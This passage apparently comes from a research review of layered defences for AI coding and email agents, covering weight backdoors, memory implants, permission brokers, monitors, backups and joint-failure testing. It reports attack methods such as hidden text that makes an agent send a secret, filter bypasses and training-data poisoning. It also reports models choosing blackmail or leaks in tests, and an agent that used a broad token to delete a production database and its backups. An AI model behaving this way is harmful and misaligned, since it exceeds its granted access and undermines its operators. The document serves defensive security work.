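The best place for a defence depends on the problem. The table below is a judgement from the evidence on each layer:

| Problem | Prevent | Detect | Contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight backdoor | Weights: compare the model with a trusted original | Monitoring: watch tool calls and network traffic from outside the agent | Tool permissions: approved destinations, no keys within reach |
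| Stored implant | Running model: control what can enter memory, templates and start-up files | Running model: compare those files with approved copies | Tool permissions: a sandbox that discards changes |
| Accidental condition | Weights: test with realistic tools and topics, which will catch some cases | Monitoring: compare error rates between topics and customers | Tool permissions, as for a weight backdoor |
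| Harm within permitted actions | Weights: reject a suspect model. Tool permissions: narrow each permission | Human review of finished work, helped by a monitor | Recovery: separate branches, delays, a way to undo changes |

Accidental triggers are the hardest to prevent because there is no tampered file to find. Matsuoka cites Anthropic's tests of models from several developers in a fictional company. The models sometimes chose blackmail or leaked information when that seemed the only way to reach a goal, but almost never did so without such a conflict. Checking where the models came from would not have revealed this behaviour. Comparing error rates can help, because a single piece of insecure code looks like an ordinary mistake. CrowdStrike compared DeepSeek-R1's responses to requests that mentioned Tibet with its responses to neutral requests, and found that mentioning Tibet made insecure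 code more likely.

Tool permissions limit the damage from three of the four problems because the broker can block a command whatever the model's reason for writing it. Since the broker covers so much, developers may rely on it for everything, and then a single fault in it could disable every defence. The network rule should therefore run on a separate gateway, under an account that the broker can't use.

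Harm within permitted actions is where limits are weakest. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, show how easily it can happen. Their agent had to upload a status report to an approved service, and hidden text told it to send a secret to the same service. They ran the agent with different combinations of safeguards:

- A strict sandbox without network access stopped all the observed harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set of tests and 12 of 24 in another.
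- A program outside the sandbox that forwarded requests to approved addresses restored the uploads. It also delivered the secrets, because it checked only the destination.
- A filter that blocked any message containing a complete line from a secret file kept the uploads working. Two attacks beat it by sending the secret value without the label in front of it.

A much smaller follow-up allowed the upload only if its content matched an approved report. This blocked both attacks, but it also rejected two harmless reports that were formatted differently. When the check ignored formatting, both harmless reports got through and both attacks still failed. A company can use this method whenever it knows in advance what a message should contain. It can't specify a bug fix in advance, so the coding agent's commits still need a monitor and a reviewer.

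A reasonable arrangement for that agent would be a network rule on a separate gateway, a monitor that uses an unrelated model, a colleague who merges the code, and backups under another login. The 1 January download would have to get past the gateway, which doesn't read text. A flaw in a commit would pass the gateway, but the monitor or the colleague might catch it before it reached customers.

### Recovery as a safeguard

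Recovery can work after every other safeguard has missed an attack, as long as the attack can't disable recovery too. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of the startup PocketOS. Railway, which hosted the database, gives its account in Abdelwahab's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had been working on an unrelated problem and treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing it. It found an access token on the user's machine and deleted the database with a single request.

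The token covered the user's entire account, although Railway also offers tokens for a single project or environment. Deletions made in Railway's dashboard took effect after 48 hours, but the older interface the agent used deleted data immediately. The request also deleted the backup records, so the backups appeared to be gone. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports the customer's complaint that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand. Railway, which keeps separate disaster backups at another site, later recovered everything.

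The ordinary backups were not an independent safeguard because the same login could be used to delete both the backups and the database. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to every interface and to the backups. Matsuoka recommends going further by preventing any agent from using the backup system's login or shortening the time it keeps copies, and by keeping at least one copy offline or under separate administration.

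A delay is useful only if somebody notices the problem before the delay ends. If the coding agent deleted a database just after midnight on Friday 1 January 2027 and the staff came back on Monday, a 48-hour delay would already have run out. Subtle damage can take much longer to find. Anthropic took 81 days to find the false police tip.

Backups can also bring an implant back. If the agent saved a malicious note in November and acted on it in January, a copy from December contains the note, so the company has to rebuild the memory rather than restore it. Matsuoka's order of response also matters:

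1. Revoke the agents' credentials, cut off egress, stop agents from synchronising or forwarding anything, make shared storage read-only and isolate the affected machines.
2. Preserve the external logs and record the exact version of every component, including templates, plugins and memory.
3. Rebuild each component from a protected source.
4. Issue new credentials, test the system and return its access gradually.

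The first step works before anyone knows the trigger or where the implant is. It requires that the company can cancel credentials quickly from an account the agents can't reach.

In the calculation above, 2.4% of attacks got past two detectors and a limit. If half of those only delete or alter data, and the company can restore the data 95% of the time, the share of attacks that cause lasting harm falls to about 1.3%, nearly all of it theft. Improving the backups further would barely change that figure, so the company would do better to work on egress next.

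### Testing whether safeguards fail separately

The direct way to test whether defences fail independently is to attack the complete system with deliberately backdoored models. Zeng and colleagues recommend this to companies that sell agent platforms, which usually test only against prompt injection. Because the testers know the trigger, they can concentrate on what happens after it appears.

The models should have different kinds of backdoor and different payloads, including some that use only permitted actions. They should run in the real harness, with fake credentials and no route to the internet. Every safeguard should record a verdict on every attack, even if another has already blocked it, so that the tester learns whether each one would have caught the attack on its own. The tester can then compare the joint miss rate with the product of the individual miss rates. If 299 varied attacks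 produce no joint miss, the company can be 95% confident that the joint miss rate for attacks of that kind is below 1%.

Next, the tester switches the safeguards off one at a time. In the example with two detectors and an enforced limit, this would give:

| Safeguards switched on | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| Both detectors and the limit | 2.4% |
| One detector and the limit | 3.0% |
| Both detectors, no limit | 8.1% |

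Losing a detector hardly changes the miss rate here, but losing the limit more than triples it. A company that had tested each safeguard separately would have expected the opposite, because each detector scores better than the limit on its own.

Safeguards can also interfere with each other. *The Price of Safety* (2026) reports that when experimenters wrapped four defences for an agent's memory around one another, one of them could no longer reach the memory and failed on every question. The experimenters noticed because the program crashed. In *NRT-Bench* (2026), which simulates control rooms run by AI agents, switching on a full set of guardrails cut the success rate of attacks by 11 to 17 percentage points when the agents used GPT-5.4 mini, but raised the success rate by almost 10 points when they used Claude Haiku 4.5. One of the agents could veto requests, and the Haiku version often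 approved requests with forged authority that the GPT version refused.

Results from one harness may not apply to another. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model refused a malicious plugin every time in Hermes Agent, but the same attack on the same model succeeded 90% and 95% of the time in two other harnesses.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) distinguishes three ways to test a set of safeguards. A tester can attack each one separately and check whether the same harmful requests get through, give identical inputs to all of them, or attack the assembled system. These methods measure different things, and only the last shows what the system's owner faces. With seven defences against jailbreaks, estimates from separate measurements were too optimistic in every comparison precise enough to tell. The estimates also predicted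 that the system would refuse 60% of a set of harmless requests, but it refused 83%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same attack twice on an undefended model. Whether a request succeeded in one run correlated strongly with whether it succeeded in the other (0.62). No pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. The safeguards may therefore fail together only because some requests are easier to get through, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts.

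No published study appears to have run backdoored agents through all five layers and measured the joint misses. Several have done part of it:

| Study | Backdoored model | Joint failures measured | Safeguards tested separately and together | Attacker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Haryati and Zychlinski | Yes | No | Only with and without tools | No |
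| Yang | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Singh and Srinivasa | No | Yes, in small numbers | Yes | No |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | No, jailbreaks of a chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The closest test with people is Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts. About 10.4% of the dangerous commands got past both the testers and the classifier, compared with the 9.5% expected if the two had failed independently. The safeguards were therefore close to independent, even though the testers added little.

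The column on adaptation matters because testing only against fixed attacks makes a defence look stronger than it is. Matsuoka cites a study in which attackers who could adapt to twelve published defences got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although almost no attacks had succeeded in the original tests of many of them. He also proposes a test of enforced limits that nobody seems to have run. It would make one limit absolute, such as a ban on all egress, and check whether a capable agent can recover the missing ability by combining its other tools.

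### Which defence should come first?

Zeng and colleagues argue that companies should treat model weights like code, auditing them before deployment and watching for later changes. The best reason to do this is that a model can cause harm through actions it is permitted to take. A network rule can't stop a model from writing subtly insecure functions, but rejecting the model can. The audit also happens before the agent has access to anything valuable.

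The comparison with code is limited. A programmer can usually work out what a program does by reading it, but Matsuoka points out that there is no mature method for tracing a suspicious pattern in the weights to a behaviour. A model from a reputable supplier could also have a backdoor. He cites an experiment in which 250 poisoned documents, or 0.00016% of the training data for the largest model, were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. That backdoor only made the models write gibberish, and a more complicated one might need more documents.

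Matsuoka would rather "make model and context trust unnecessary for confidentiality and integrity". A company that follows this advice assumes the model is compromised and limits what it can do. Six government agencies from five countries take a similar view in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They say companies should never give agents broad or unrestricted access and should use them only for low-risk tasks. In a passage that TinyFish quotes, they recommend "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

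The two positions overlap a good deal in practice. Zeng and colleagues also advise companies to limit permissions, and Matsuoka's first recommendation is to record and verify every component, including the weights. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft's security team recommends both. The positions differ mainly over what a company should do first if it can't do everything.

The more serious objection is that a useful agent needs authority too broad to limit. An email assistant must read private messages, take in text from strangers and write to people outside the company, which together make up the "lethal trifecta". The strict sandbox that Singh and Srinivasa tested was safe partly because it stopped the agent from doing its job. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that restricting an agent's scope may make it less useful.

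Much of the authority that agents hold is unnecessary, however. The PocketOS agent was working on a test environment, and a token limited to that environment could not have deleted the live database. A company can also grant a permission for one task and revoke it afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum considers this promising but still lists it as an open problem, partly because it works poorly for recurring jobs. For example, a user might have to approve the same calendar update every morning.

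For most agents, limits and recovery are a better place to start than auditing the weights. They help with both planted and accidental triggers, and a company can test them without knowing the trigger. Auditing deserves more of the budget when the agent's permitted work is dangerous, such as writing security software.

Some agents will still need broad authority all the time, and for them, delaying some actions may be more practical than banning them. An email assistant could reply immediately to people its owner already writes to and hold messages to new addresses for a few hours. The owner would then have time to stop a leak to a stranger, but not a leak to an existing contact whose account the attacker had taken over.
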